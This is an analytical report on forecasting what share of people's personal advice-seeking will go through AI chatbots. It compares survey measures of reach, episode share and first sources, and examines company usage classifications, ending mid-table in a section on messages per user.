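# Forecasting what share of human advice-seeking will go through AI

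## What counts as advice routed through AI

People have long taken questions about their own lives to relatives, friends, priests, doctors and lawyers, and later to search engines. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, they have also taken them to chatbots, programs that converse in ordinary language. Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude are also widely used. Forecasting the share of advice-seeking that goes through AI means estimating in what fraction of cases people looking for guidance or support in some future year will ask an AI system.

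Estimates of how many US adults used AI for health information in summer 2026 differ by a factor of four. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 34% ever use chatbots for health, based on a Pew Research Center survey from June 2026. Three weeks later, the polling firm YouGov asked 2,494 US adults where they had first turned for health information in the previous three months, and 8% named an AI tool. Both figures can be right, because Pew counted any use while YouGov counted only people who turned to AI first. A forecast for 2036 therefore has to specify which measure it uses.

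### The help that belongs in the count

The unit is the advice episode, meaning one occasion when a person seeks guidance or support about their own life, from any source. It includes three kinds of help.

Personal guidance is an answer to what a particular person should do, such as whether to take a job or how to reply to an angry sister. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) uses nearly the same definition. Emotional support is a separate category. *From Dyads to Groups* (2026), a study of support from chatbots, includes empathy, encouragement, validation and sympathy in it, and puts advice, referral and teaching under informational support. Consultation before a decision is a third category, in which someone facing a definite choice talks it over or checks the facts without necessarily wanting a verdict.

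Consultation needs its own category because the word "advice" can be too narrow to cover it. Dalal and Bonaccio's *What types of advice do decision-makers prefer?* (2010) notes that researchers had usually defined advice as a recommendation to pick one option, and adds three more types: a recommendation against an option, information about the options, and a recommendation on how to decide. A person who asks a chatbot to compare two mortgages, and then chooses alone, has received advice in this wider sense. In the Pew survey, 15% of adults said they use chatbots to help decide whether to go to a doctor, which is a clear example of consultation.

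The three kinds overlap in practice. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 228 people described a personal situation on which they wanted advice and rated the kinds of support they wanted from either an AI system or someone close to them. They looked to those close to them especially for emotional support and for esteem, meaning validation and recognition of their strengths. But when 391 other participants discussed their situations with a chatbot, a flattering version provided both. A conversation that starts as a request for advice can easily turn to comfort, so an episode that fits two of the kinds should count only once.

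Delegating a decision is different from asking for advice, which leaves the choice with the asker (Blunden, 2019). Someone who tells an AI agent to pick and buy the cheapest travel insurance has delegated the decision, but if the agent first proposes a policy for the person to consider, that counts as advice. The distinction matters more for 2041 than it does now because delegation could replace some advice-seeking, and a forecaster who counted them together would miss that shift.

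Requests for general information or for help with schoolwork or paid work don't count. "What is a normal blood pressure?" is general information, while "mine was 150 this morning, should I ring the surgery?" is personal guidance. Asking which university to choose counts, but asking for help with the application essay does not. Asking for help with an email to a client doesn't count either, but asking how to deal with a bullying manager does, because it concerns the asker's own career. Wording alone can't always settle whether a question counts, since a pharmacology student and a patient wondering whether to stop taking a drug may type the same question about its side effects.

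The categories in company reports were not designed to separate advice from other requests. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* classes 49% of messages as "Asking", which includes trivia and office questions as well as personal ones. Its "Practical Guidance" category seems closer to advice. It made up 28.3% of messages, but tutoring and teaching alone accounted for 10.2%, according to forklightning, the newsletter of the economist David Deming, who co-wrote the underlying study. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, add that the category does not separate a question about symptoms from one about religious practice. Neither the 49% nor the 28.3% can therefore be read as the share of messages that seek advice.

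### Four measures that people confuse

Suppose a woman finds a lump in her neck on a Sunday. She asks a chatbot that night, calls her sister on Monday and sees her doctor on Thursday. The doctor recommends a scan, and she has it. This is one problem with three advice episodes. AI's share is 100% if we measure reach, because she used AI at least once, 33% if we count episodes, 100% if we count only the first source she consulted, and 0% if we count only the source that settled what she did, which was the doctor.

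Reach is the percentage of people who use AI for advice at all within a stated period. It is the easiest of the four measures to collect and the easiest to overinterpret. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026) reports that one in ten US adults use chatbots for emotional support, but that tenth includes both people who tried it once and people who do it nightly. Reach figures for different sources can also add up to more than 100%, because one person can use several. Fierce Healthcare's *US adults still turn to providers for accurate health information* lists seven sources from which Americans get health information at least sometimes, from healthcare providers at 85% to AI chatbots at 22%, and the seven figures total 360%. AI could therefore reach every adult in the country without any other source losing a user.

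Forecasters also need to check which group a reach figure is a percentage of. According to Fox Business' *Most Americans still trust financial advisors over AI tools*, 18% of people who had sought financial guidance in the past year had used AI for it. About three-quarters of Americans had sought any, so the figure for all adults is closer to 13 or 14%.

Episode share is the number of AI advice episodes divided by the number of advice episodes from all sources. It comes closest to what most people mean by "what share of advice will go through AI", and it is the quantity to forecast. Ordinary survey questions can't measure it directly, because respondents would have to recall every conversation in which they asked anyone for help.

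The share of first sources is the percentage of problems that people take to AI before anyone or anything else. The nearest available figure is YouGov's 8%, compared with 24% for search engines, 22% for healthcare professionals and 12% for friends or family. However, this is a percentage of people rather than problems, so someone with one problem counts as much as someone with eleven. The share of first sources also leaves out any sources people consult afterwards. If everyone took every problem to AI first and then to a doctor and a friend, AI's share of first sources would be 100%, but its episode share would be a third.

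The last measure is the share of decisions in which AI was the most influential source. The Pew Research Center measured something similar for the internet in March 2005, when it asked internet users about big decisions such as buying a car, choosing a college or helping someone through a major illness. Pew then asked the 39% who said the internet had played a crucial or important part which source mattered most. Of these, 57% named online information and 37% named offline information, so online information was the most important source for about 22% of all internet users.

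People can use AI for advice without being much influenced by it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants divided a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. They preferred the AI's advice to a human's, but neither changed how they divided the money. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) found partial influence among 400 South Korean employees who chose a pension portfolio, received an AI recommendation and could then revise their choice. Those who revised typically moved about halfway towards the recommendation. AI's influence on people's lives could therefore be much smaller than its forecast share of advice-seeking episodes.

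### The formula

For one area of life, such as health, and one period, such as a month:

episode share = (population × reach × intensity) / all advice episodes

Intensity is the number of advice episodes that an AI user brings to AI within the period. The top line, reach times intensity, is a count of AI episodes. Reach and intensity must refer to the same period. Multiplying the number of people who have ever asked a chatbot about health by the number of episodes a regular user brings each month would greatly inflate the result.

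Health researchers have long measured help-seeking per head of population over a fixed period. *The landscape of medical care consumption in Israel* (Yosef, Kiderman and colleagues, 2022) cites the 1961 study that introduced this method, in which 75% of people felt ill in a given month, 25% sought medical help and 1% went into hospital. In a survey of 3,148 people reported in *Having a family doctor was associated with lower utilization*, 33.6% had consulted someone in the previous four weeks. The average across all respondents was 0.71 consultations, which implies 2.1 for each person who consulted anyone. Surveys of AI advice rarely provide the data to calculate how often each user seeks it.

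Intensity has to be a mean, and a few heavy users can dominate a mean. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) records how often 121 study participants asked chatbots for advice on personal decisions. Of these, 15 never did, 28 did so a few times a month, and 10 did so several times a day. If we assign rough monthly counts to the answers (half an episode for "less than once a month", then 3, 12, 30 and 90 for the steps above it), the median participant has 3 episodes a month, the mean is about 15, and the ten heaviest users account for half of the total. Use may well be similarly skewed across a whole country, but the level will not carry over because the participants were already keen chatbot users.

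Suppose 100 adults have 1,000 advice episodes a month between them. Twenty of them take 3 episodes each to AI, and half of those 60 are questions they would not otherwise have asked anyone. Reach is 20%, and episode share is 60 out of 1,000, or 6%. The 30 questions that would have gone unasked are induced demand, so without AI there would have been only 970 episodes. Displacement covers the other 30, which AI took from other sources. That is 30 out of 970, or about 3%. A headline that one in five people ask AI for advice could therefore be true even if friends, doctors and search engines together lost only about 3% of their episodes. The one-half figure is assumed, and researchers cannot tell from chat transcripts whom a user would have asked instead.

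If all of the same hundred adults used AI, still 3 times a month each and with half of those episodes induced, AI would handle 300 episodes out of a total that had risen to 1,120, or 27%. Because everyone would already be using AI, any forecast above 27% under these assumptions has to assume that people will bring more of their questions to it. A curve fitted to the number of users can't show whether they will.

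Areas of life differ, so the total has to be built up from them. Each area's episode share gets a weight equal to that area's part of all advice episodes, and the weighted shares are then added. With invented figures for the same hundred adults:

| Area of life | All episodes | Taken to AI | Episode share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 200 | 24 | 12% |
| Career | 100 | 15 | 15% |
| Money | 100 | 9 | 9% |
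| Relationships and moods | 600 | 12 | 2% |
| All areas | 1,000 | 60 | 6% |

An unweighted average of the four shares would be 9.5%, well above the true 6%, because it ignores how much of human advice is about other people and one's own feelings. The weights must come from all advice-seeking, not from the mix of topics in chatbot conversations, which already reflects what people choose to bring to a chatbot. Weighting by episodes also counts a question about a haircut the same as one about chemotherapy. A forecaster who cares about stakes could weight by the money or health at risk instead, but should say that this forecasts a different quantity.

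### Borderline cases

The largest of these is the AI summary that a search engine shows above its results. Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* (2026) found that 60% of US adults say they ever read them, far more than use chatbots for health. The US government's *Health Information National Trends Survey* has respondents exclude these summaries when reporting their use of AI tools, and Roy Chowdhury and Garimella likewise consider only deliberate chatbot use.

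Counting AI summaries in search results as AI advice can change the estimate a great deal. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found Google's summaries on 13.7% of queries overall but on 64.7% of those phrased as questions. For health information, 24% of Americans turn to a search engine first and 8% turn to AI first. If those two rates apply to the 24%, and everyone shown a summary relies on it, AI's share of first sources rises from 8% to between 11% and 24%.

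It is better to leave summaries out, because the person did not choose to ask an AI and may not have noticed one. This rule will get harder to apply as more searches become conversations. *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews* (Goodwin, 2026) reported that AI Mode, Google's conversational search, accounted for 6.8% of searches in one traffic firm's data for October 2026, and that prompts per session had more than doubled since January. A search should count as an AI episode from the point where the person types a follow-up question to the AI. Few conventional searches may be left by 2036, so a careful forecast would give a second figure that includes summaries.

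When a doctor checks a diagnosis with an AI system, AI shapes the advice but the patient never uses it. The government survey sensibly asks about providers' use of AI separately from patients' own. An episode counts as human or AI according to whom or what the person asked. A patient who sees a doctor has had a human episode even if the doctor consulted AI, and so has someone whose friend checks ChatGPT before replying without mentioning it. This rule will understate AI's influence if professionals come to rely on it heavily, but the alternative requires information that advice-seekers don't have and so couldn't report in a survey. A question asked on someone else's behalf counts once, for the person who asks it. A daughter who asks a chatbot about care homes for her father, for example, is making a decision in her own life.

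People often consult several sources about one problem. Gallup found that over half of people who had recently used AI for health did so because they like to do their own research before or after seeing a doctor. If the sources are consulted on separate occasions, as with the lump in the neck, each occasion counts as its own episode, and the shares of all sources still add up to 100%. If a couple asks a chatbot and each other the same question within ten minutes, that is one episode with two sources, and the cleanest treatment is to credit each source with half. If 20 of the 60 AI episodes in the example were shared in this way, AI's count would fall to 50 and its share of episodes from 6% to 5%.

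Chat logs also make it hard to tell where one episode of advice-seeking ends and the next begins. Deming noted that many people keep a single never-ending ChatGPT conversation that jumps from topic to topic, so one logged conversation may cover a month of separate worries. A single worry may also take forty messages. Estimating episodes from counts of messages or conversations therefore requires a conversion rate, which is itself an estimate.

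## What surveys say about current use

Surveys can measure reach more directly than any other part of the formula, but published figures for personal and emotional use range from 4% to 67%. Most of that spread comes from differences in who answered, what counted as use, and how often people had to use AI to be counted. Once adjusted for these differences, figures from the main surveys fall between 10% and about 20% of adults.

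### The main surveys

The most dependable US figures come from Pew Research Center (2026), which surveyed 5,119 adults between 17 and 23 February 2026. Pew asked whether people ever use an AI chatbot like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, and showed a list of purposes only to the 49% who said they do. Of these users, 42% use chatbots to get medical advice (20% of all adults), 40% to get diet and fitness information (20%), 20% "for emotional support or advice" (10%) and 8% for companionship (4%).

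The age breakdown in Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) gives these percentages of all adults in each group:

| Ever use chatbots for | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 27% | 25% | 17% | 11% |
| Diet and fitness information | 30% | 25% | 14% | 7% |
| Emotional support or advice | 20% | 13% | 4% | 2% |
| Companionship | 7% | 6% | 2% | 1% |

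Using AI for emotional support is ten times as common in the youngest group as in the oldest, but using it for medical advice is only about two and a half times as common. A single growth curve for "AI advice" would hide that difference.

Pew's 10% figure doesn't measure all use of AI for personal guidance. The list had no item for careers, money or relationships, and someone who asks ChatGPT whether to accept a job offer may not think of that as "emotional support or advice".

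Pew's great advantage is that it recruits people by writing to randomly chosen addresses. Its postal list covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population, according to the methodology of Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). This kind of sample, called a probability sample, allows Pew to calculate a margin of error, here 1.6 percentage points. However, most people who receive a letter ignore it, and others drop out later, so the overall response rate is only 3%. Weighting can correct for the age or education of those who stayed away, but not for an unmeasured dislike of technology.

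Most other surveys rely on people who have signed up to answer questionnaires online. YouGov interviewed 4,268 internet-using US adults for Elon University in North Carolina in May 2026 and kept 4,031 after matching them to census data. Rainie and Husser (2026), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, classed 27% of those 4,031 as "companion users", meaning they had used AI for at least one of seven social, emotional or personal purposes in the previous six months.

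British pollsters have asked more directly about advice. In October 2026 the Social Market Foundation, a London think tank, published a survey of 2,000 adults in which 21% said they use chatbots for personal guidance. Among Generation Z adults, roughly those born since 1997, the figure was 42%, according to Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users*. The polling company Ipsos got a similar overall result in *Nearly one in five give Britons turn to AI for personal advice*, where 18% had used AI for advice on personal problems and 11% had used it as a companion or someone to talk to.

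The highest figure comes from the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which runs regular online consultations about AI in some 70 countries. CIP's *How the World Lives with AI* puts use of AI for emotional support at 67% monthly, 43% weekly and 15% daily. The data come from three rounds between March and August 2025, each with about 1,000 participants, according to a note in CIP's *People are relying on AI for emotional support*.

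### Why the figures run from 4% to 67%

Changing the base can double an estimate. Pew's 10% and 20% for emotional support describe the same people, first as a share of all adults and then as a share of chatbot users. The base matters even more for the 67% figure for monthly use of AI for emotional support in 2025. CIP presents it as a share of "people", while Pillay, in *‘We May Have a Crisis on Our Hands’*, gives two-thirds as a share of people who regularly use AI. Pillay's version is the only plausible one, because *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) cites an estimate that 17.8% of the world's working-age population used generative AI by early 2026.

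The length of the list matters just as much. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), the illustrated report on the Elon survey, sets out the seven purposes that qualified someone as a companion user. One of them is "to amuse or entertain themselves", and it was by far the most common. Multiplying each purpose by 27% gives its approximate share of all online adults:

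| Purpose in the past six months | Share of companion users | Share of online adults |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 66% | 18% |
| Personal advice | 38% | 10% |
| Discussing feelings | 32% | 9% |
| Sharing thoughts and experiences | 29% | 8% |
| Company when lonely | 20% | 5% |
| Role-play | 17% | 5% |
| Romantic chat | 9% | 2% |

The 10% for personal advice and 5% for loneliness are close to Pew's 10% and 4%, even though the two surveys used different samples and wording. Some people both sought advice and discussed their feelings, so adding those two rows would count them twice. The share of online adults who did either is between 10%, if the two groups overlap as much as possible, and 19%, if they don't overlap at all. The 27% headline figure is therefore too high as a measure of advice-seeking.

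A commercial survey shows the same effect. In Kantar's *The rise of AI as a source of emotional support*, 54% of consumers across several countries had used AI for at least one of the listed emotional and well-being purposes. Only 29% had used it for the most common purpose, personal coaching or motivation, and 25% had used it for mental well-being support.

Small changes in wording can also produce large differences among the same respondents. The Bennett School (2025), a policy institute at Cambridge University, published survey results from 750 people in the UK. Nearly 1 in 20 said they rely on AI for emotional support, but about 1 in 5 had at least once followed a chatbot's relationship or dating advice over that of a therapist or trusted friend. The second figure includes people who did this only once, whereas relying on AI implies a habit.

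In the Elon survey, 38% of companion users ticked advice on personal matters, such as relationships, friendships or life choices, on a list of purposes. Later, 53% of the same people agreed with the statement that they turn to AI for advice on difficult situations with other people. The second topic is narrower, so its figure should have been lower. People tend to agree with statements in questionnaires, which may partly explain the difference and is a good reason to prefer the tick-box figure.

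Estimates differ by a similar amount depending on how often people must use chatbots for advice to be counted. Enock and Margetts asked UK residents who use chatbots at least weekly how often they do so for personal and emotional support, such as talking through relationship problems or getting help with important decisions. Of these, 12% said very often, 19% occasionally, 24% very rarely and 45% never. Enock and Margetts combine the first two groups and report 31%. The same answers could give 55% if those who said very rarely were included, or 12% if only those who said very often were counted.

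CIP's monthly threshold should have made its figure lower than Pew's "ever" figure for chatbot users, which was 20%, but it was more than three times as high. The gap probably reflects who took part, since people willing to join an online consultation about AI, through an interface that uses AI, are likely to be unusually keen on the technology.

Enock and Margetts' own survey helps gauge this effect. They recruited 2,002 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and balanced them by age, gender and region to resemble the UK population. Of these, 93% had used a chatbot, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC that Enock and Margetts cite. Balancing a sample by age and region doesn't help much if everybody in it spends a lot of time online, and 59% of the Prolific participants had a degree.

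*From Chatbots to Confidants* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 4,641 people in seven countries and found that use of AI for emotional support ranged from 20% in France to 59% in the UK. The UK figure is unlikely to hold for the British public as a whole, since only 58% of them had ever used a chatbot for any purpose. Ipsos and the Social Market Foundation put the British figure for emotional support at about a third of the one in the study.

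A US survey about mental health gives a similarly inflated result. Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, found that 35% of 1,805 adults aged 18 to 49 used AI in a typical week to discuss or deal with mental health concerns. In Pew's figures for roughly the same ages, between 13% and 20% had *ever* used chatbots for emotional support or advice. The survey invitation mentioned mental health but not AI, and it seems to have attracted people with experience of the subject, since 70% had seen a mental health professional at some point. Ueda and colleagues warn against treating their percentages as national estimates.

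### The figures on a common base

The next table converts the main survey results into approximate shares of all adults. It multiplies Enock and Margetts's 31% by the share of the UK public who use chatbots at least weekly (35%, according to the Ipsos survey for the BBC). It multiplies CIP's 67% by the share of working-age people worldwide who use generative AI (17.8%).

| Survey | What counted | Published figure | Approximate share of adults |
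|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, US | Emotional support or advice, ever | 20% of chatbot users | 10% |
| Rainie and Husser, US | Personal advice, past six months | 38% of companion users | 10% (online adults) |
| Enock and Margetts, UK | Personal and emotional support, at least occasionally | 31% of weekly users | 11% |
| CIP, about 70 countries | Emotional support, monthly | 67% of participants | 12% (working age) |
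| Ipsos, Britain | Advice on personal problems, ever | 18% of adults | 18% |
| Social Market Foundation, Britain | Personal guidance | 21% of adults | 21% |

The first four rows agree partly by luck. Both conversions assume that chatbot users on a survey panel behave like chatbot users in general, but panel members may well confide in AI more, which would make the estimates too high. The Enock and Margetts row also leaves out everyone who uses a chatbot less than once a week, which lowers its estimate because some of them must occasionally ask it something personal. The CIP row is the weakest because it combines a 2025 sample with a 2026 estimate of users.

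It is harder to explain why the last two British figures are about twice the American ones. Differences in wording are a likelier cause than a real difference between the countries. "Personal problems" and "personal guidance" cover a quarrel with a landlord, whereas "emotional support or advice" may not. *From Chatbots to Confidants* found a large gap in its raw results, with 59% in the UK against 31.5% in the US, but after adjusting for age, religion, marital status and social position, it found Britons and Americans almost equally inclined to use AI for emotional support.

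None of these surveys covers the full range of advice in this forecast, which includes health, money and careers. The closest is a poll for Uswitch, a British price-comparison service. Advanced Television's *Research* (2026) reported its finding that 43% of UK adults had sought a chatbot's advice on a personal matter, most often about those three topics. Uswitch has a commercial interest in striking numbers, so the figure deserves some caution. But it isn't implausible, because those topics account for a large part of what people need advice on.

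Pew's results put the share of US adults who use chatbots for advice between 20%, the share who use them for medical advice, and 49%, the share who use them for anything. Including people who use them for emotional support could raise the minimum to as much as 30%, if none of those people also use them for medical advice. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 34% used chatbots for health, which suggests that the true share is well above 20%, although some of those people will have wanted only general information. The rise from 20% to 34% in four months doesn't show growth, because "health" covers much more than "medical advice".

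### Growth among people aged 12 to 21

Measuring growth requires asking the same question at two dates. For advice, the closest example is a pair of US surveys of people aged 12 to 21. The share who had asked AI for mental health advice rose from about one in eight in the first survey to almost one in five in the second.

In *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*, McBain, Bozick and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,058 young people in February and March 2025. They asked whether respondents had used generative AI for advice or help when feeling sad, angry or nervous, and 13.1% said they had. In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,009 young people in November 2025 and found 19.2%, a relative increase of 47%. Both surveys drew on panels with randomly selected households, which is rare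 in this field. Powell (2026), in *AI use surging for mental health help among young people*, puts the increase at 60%, which comes from dividing a rounded "one in five" by a rounded "one in eight".

Differences between the two surveys complicate the comparison. The 2026 paper dates the earlier survey to 2024, but the dates in the 2025 paper put the two only eight or nine months apart, so the increase of almost half took less than a year. The researchers also changed the question to ask about "AI chatbots" instead of "generative AI", a term that a 12-year-old may not know, and added feeling stressed to the list of moods. Stress is common enough that this addition alone could have raised the figure. The second survey also used one panel instead of two.

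The second sample was also older. After weighting, 12- to 14-year-olds, who use AI for this purpose much less than older teenagers, made up 30% of the first sample but only 20% of the second. Adjusting the second survey to the first sample's age mix gives about 18%, which removes roughly one point of the six-point rise. Given sampling error, samples of this size are compatible with a true increase of about 3 to 9 points, and allowing for the effect of weighting would widen that range.

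Most of the growth seems to have been among under-18s. The share among those aged 18 to 21 rose only from 22.2% to 24.1%, though this apparent standstill is uncertain because the first survey included only 147 people in that age group. The overall averages imply that the share among younger respondents doubled, from about 8% to about 16%. *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* (Silberling, 2026) reports a figure between those two, from a separate Pew survey which found that 12% of US teenagers use chatbots for emotional support or advice.

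For forecasting episode share, the answers about frequency matter more than the headline figure. In the first survey, 65.5% of those who had sought such advice from AI did so at least monthly, compared with 42.8% in the second. As a share of all young people, monthly users went from 8.6% to 8.2%, a difference within the margin of error. The share who had tried it but used it less than monthly rose from 4.5% to 11%.

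| Share of all respondents | Early 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ever asked AI for mental health advice | 13.1% | 19.2% |
| At least monthly | 8.6% | 8.2% |
| Less than monthly | 4.5% | 11.0% |

On these figures, reach grew by almost half while the number of regular users stayed flat. New users may need time to form a habit, in which case monthly use will rise later. Or the early adopters may have been the people with the greatest need, and later ones may remain occasional users. Two surveys aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, but a forecaster who extended the 47% rise would be projecting reach, which had little to do with the number of advice-seeking episodes.

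### Whom people turn to first

Very few surveys ask whether AI is the first source people turn to with a problem. In a Korean poll from August 2026, the recruitment platform Catch asked 1,110 Generation Z job-seekers whom they go to first when something is troubling them. *사람보다 네가 더 좋아…AI에게 속마음 털어놓는 시대* (김, 2026) reported the answers: friends 31%, generative AI 26%, family 18%, a partner 13%, a mentor 5%, a professional counsellor 4% and others 3%. Of all respondents, 70% had confided a worry to AI at some point, and 76% of those had acted on its advice.

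We can't infer much from these results about young Koreans, and even less about Koreans in general. The respondents were all looking for work, so many of their worries were probably about applications and careers, which a chatbot can help with a lot and which they may find tiresome to discuss with a parent. The poll was about the use of generative AI, so respondents would already have been thinking about AI when they reached the question. If Catch had drawn its sample of 1,110 at random, the margin of error would be about 3 points, but that margin doesn't cover any of these problems. Each person also gave one answer for all their problems, so the 26% is a share of people rather than of problems, as in YouGov's health survey.

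US data suggest how unusual the Korean poll's respondents are. In Pew's survey, 20% of Americans aged 18 to 29 had ever used chatbots for emotional support or advice. Even if all of those users always asked a chatbot first, AI's share for such problems would still be below the Korean figure. The Korean poll is best treated as evidence of how high the share can already go in a favourable group.

Ueda and colleagues come close to asking the same question in the US, but their summary is misleading. They write that nearly 60% of respondents would turn first to family and nearly 60% to friends, which can't both be shares of first choices because they total more than 100%. Respondents chose up to three sources they usually turn to and then ranked them, so the figures are evidently the shares who chose each source at any rank.

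No random-sample survey appears to have asked people whom they go to first with a personal problem and offered AI as an answer. YouGov's 8% for health information is still the best available figure for a whole adult population, although YouGov's panel consists of volunteers. If Pew asked a question like Catch's separately about health, money, work and relationships, the results would be more useful for this forecast than another estimate of how many people have ever tried a chatbot.

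### Errors in what people report

All these figures depend on people knowing what they did and being willing to admit it. People may be unwilling to admit using AI for emotional support. In the second youth survey, 63.3% of those who had asked AI for mental health advice had told nobody. They have some reason to be discreet. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* (2026) reports that in a June 2026 Pew survey, 39% of adults thought chatbots do more to hurt than help people who use them for loneliness, while 19% thought the opposite. Teenagers may also have held back because they doubted that their answers would stay private, since an adult in the household had to agree before they could take part.

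Embarrassment probably doesn't distort the adult figures much. People admit more to a screen than to an interviewer, and 4,930 of Pew's 5,119 respondents answered online. Among people who don't use chatbots, only 3% gave fear of being judged as a major reason for not using them, and 11% as a minor one. Using a chatbot carries little stigma, though confiding in one may carry more.

Forgetting affects estimates of how often people ask AI for advice more than estimates of how many have ever done so. Most people can remember whether they have ever discussed their marriage with ChatGPT. They are less likely to remember a single question about a rash fourteen months ago, and very few could say how many such questions they asked last month. Asking about a fixed period, such as Elon's six months, helps, but it can lead to overcounting because people often remember events as more recent than they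 were. Ueda and colleagues asked about "a typical week", which encourages respondents to describe their habits at their busiest. Survey data are therefore a weak basis for estimating how often people ask AI for advice.

People may also use AI without recognising it. Pew didn't ask people about advice if they said they don't use chatbots, so its advice figures would miss someone who types a question to Meta AI inside WhatsApp and thinks of it as searching WhatsApp. Other responses to Pew suggest that many people are unsure what counts as using AI. Two-thirds of adults said they interact with AI at least several times a week, but only about a third said they use chatbots that often. When Pew asked whether they ever read AI summaries in search results, 10% weren't sure.

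Careless answers have the opposite effect, and they distort small percentages most. Suppose 4% of a sample click through a paid questionnaire at random, so that half of them say yes to any given question. If 40% of people really use AI for some purpose, the estimate would still be about 40%, but if only 4% do, it would be nearly 6%, which is almost half too high. Pew checks for such patterns and removed seven respondents because of them, but commercial polls vary in how thoroughly they check. This error most affects figures for companionship and daily emotional support, and any growth rates that forecasters calculate from them.

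## What chatbot companies' usage data show

Chatbot companies keep records of conversations, so their counts don't depend on anyone's memory. Their usage data are therefore the best evidence on how often people bring personal questions to AI, which is what surveys measure worst. But the results depend heavily on the categories a company chooses. In OpenAI's main study, the share of ChatGPT messages that could count as advice is 28.3% under a broad category and 1.9% under a narrow one. Anthropic's figure for Claude, about 6% of conversations, falls in between.

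### How companies classify chats that nobody reads

The company draws a sample of conversations and removes names and other identifying details. A language model then reads each conversation, or each message, and gives it a label from a list. Researchers see only the labels. HBS AI Institute's *Here's What People Actually Do With ChatGPT* reports that when OpenAI's researchers compared usage with people's jobs, an outside firm held the data as an extra precaution and ran only pre-approved queries about groups.

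In a sample of a million conversations, the margin of error for a category that makes up 2% of the total is only about 0.03 percentage points. Which conversations could enter the sample matters much more than chance. A programmer who opens 40 chats a week is twenty times as likely to turn up in a random sample of chats as someone who opens two. The sampling dates matter too, because tutoring follows the school year and people talk more about relationships in February.

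The labels depend on the researchers' instructions to the classifier. Anthropic's *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025) prints these instructions in full. The classifier, a small version of Claude, first decided whether a conversation was mainly about producing content. It excluded cover letters as content but kept personal letters to friends. It then assigned each remaining conversation to one of six emotional categories or to "other". Because it ignored attached files, it could easily misjudge a chat in which someone uploaded a blood test and typed only "should I worry?"

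A category scheme can also require a single label where several apply. One chat about trouble at work may cover how to handle a colleague, how to get promoted and whether the person is burning out. Anthropic's 2025 scheme allowed several labels for such a chat. OpenAI's allows one topic per message, so a question about whether to leave a job that is wrecking a marriage gets only one label.

Researchers test the classifier by labelling some conversations themselves and comparing their labels with its labels. At Anthropic, three people labelled 11 conversations, settled their disagreements and then labelled 100 more independently. They agreed with Claude 93.9% of the time on whether a chat was content creation and 84.3% of the time on the type of emotional conversation. With 100 conversations, the second figure could be off by about seven points either way. The conversations came from users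 who had chosen to share them, for instance by sending feedback or reporting a bug, and may be easier or harder to label than ordinary ones.

High agreement doesn't guarantee an accurate share when the category is rare. Suppose 2% of conversations really are about relationships. The classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of everything else. It is right about 98% of the time, but it reports a share of 3.8%, nearly double the truth, because the few errors come from a very large pile. Careless answers inflate small survey percentages in the same way. If a company published both error rates, anyone could undo the damage:

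true share = (measured share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

In the example, that is (3.76 − 2) / (90 − 2), which gives back the 2%. A single agreement rate isn't enough for this correction, because it mixes the two kinds of error.

### The ChatGPT study

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues, 2025), a working paper by OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard, is the largest published classification of ChatGPT use. It covers the period from the product's launch to July 2025, when about 10% of the world's adults had adopted it. OpenAI puts the sample at 1.5 million conversations and HBS AI Institute puts it at about 1.1 million, from May 2024 to June 2025, but either is large enough. The sample includes only consumer plans, so it leaves out people using ChatGPT through an employer's account.

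The researchers classified messages individually, showing the classifier up to ten earlier messages for context. They sorted the messages into 24 topics, grouped under broader headings. Besides tutoring, Practical Guidance includes how-to advice, creative ideas, and health, fitness, beauty and self-care. Relationships and Personal Reflection is a much smaller topic, with a 1.9% share. United Nations University cites that figure to argue against the idea that AI is becoming everyone's therapist.

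That rebuttal is fair but limited, because 1.9% is a poor measure of advice-seeking. It excludes a question about a worrying mole, for example, which counts as health, under Practical Guidance. Practical Guidance as a whole is too broad a measure, since it also includes algebra lessons and ideas for a birthday party.

A second set of labels sorts the same messages by purpose. It classes 11% of them as "Expressing", which OpenAI describes as usually involving personal reflection, exploration and play. This share is higher than the 1.9% figure partly because Expressing also includes idle conversation and role-play, as *What ChatGPT Users Want* notes. A forecaster who used either figure for emotional use could be off by a factor of almost six.

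The study's clearest trend is that non-work messages rose from 53% of the total to 73% in about a year. Work messages grew by a factor of 3.4 and non-work messages by a factor of 8. More than two-thirds of the growth in non-work use happened within groups of people who had joined at the same time, so it came mainly from existing users, who seem to have found more personal uses for the product, rather than from new users with different interests.

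If people use chatbots more intensively as they gain experience, AI's share of advice can keep rising after the number of users stops growing. However, "non-work" also covers homework, recipes and trivia, so the share of non-work messages could rise by 20 points without any change in the share that seek advice.

### Messages per user

In July 2025, people sent ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week, according to Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing software. ChatGPT then had 700 million weekly users, so the average was about 26 messages each. Multiplying by the study's shares gives the number in each category:

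| Category | Share of messages | Messages per week | Per user per week |
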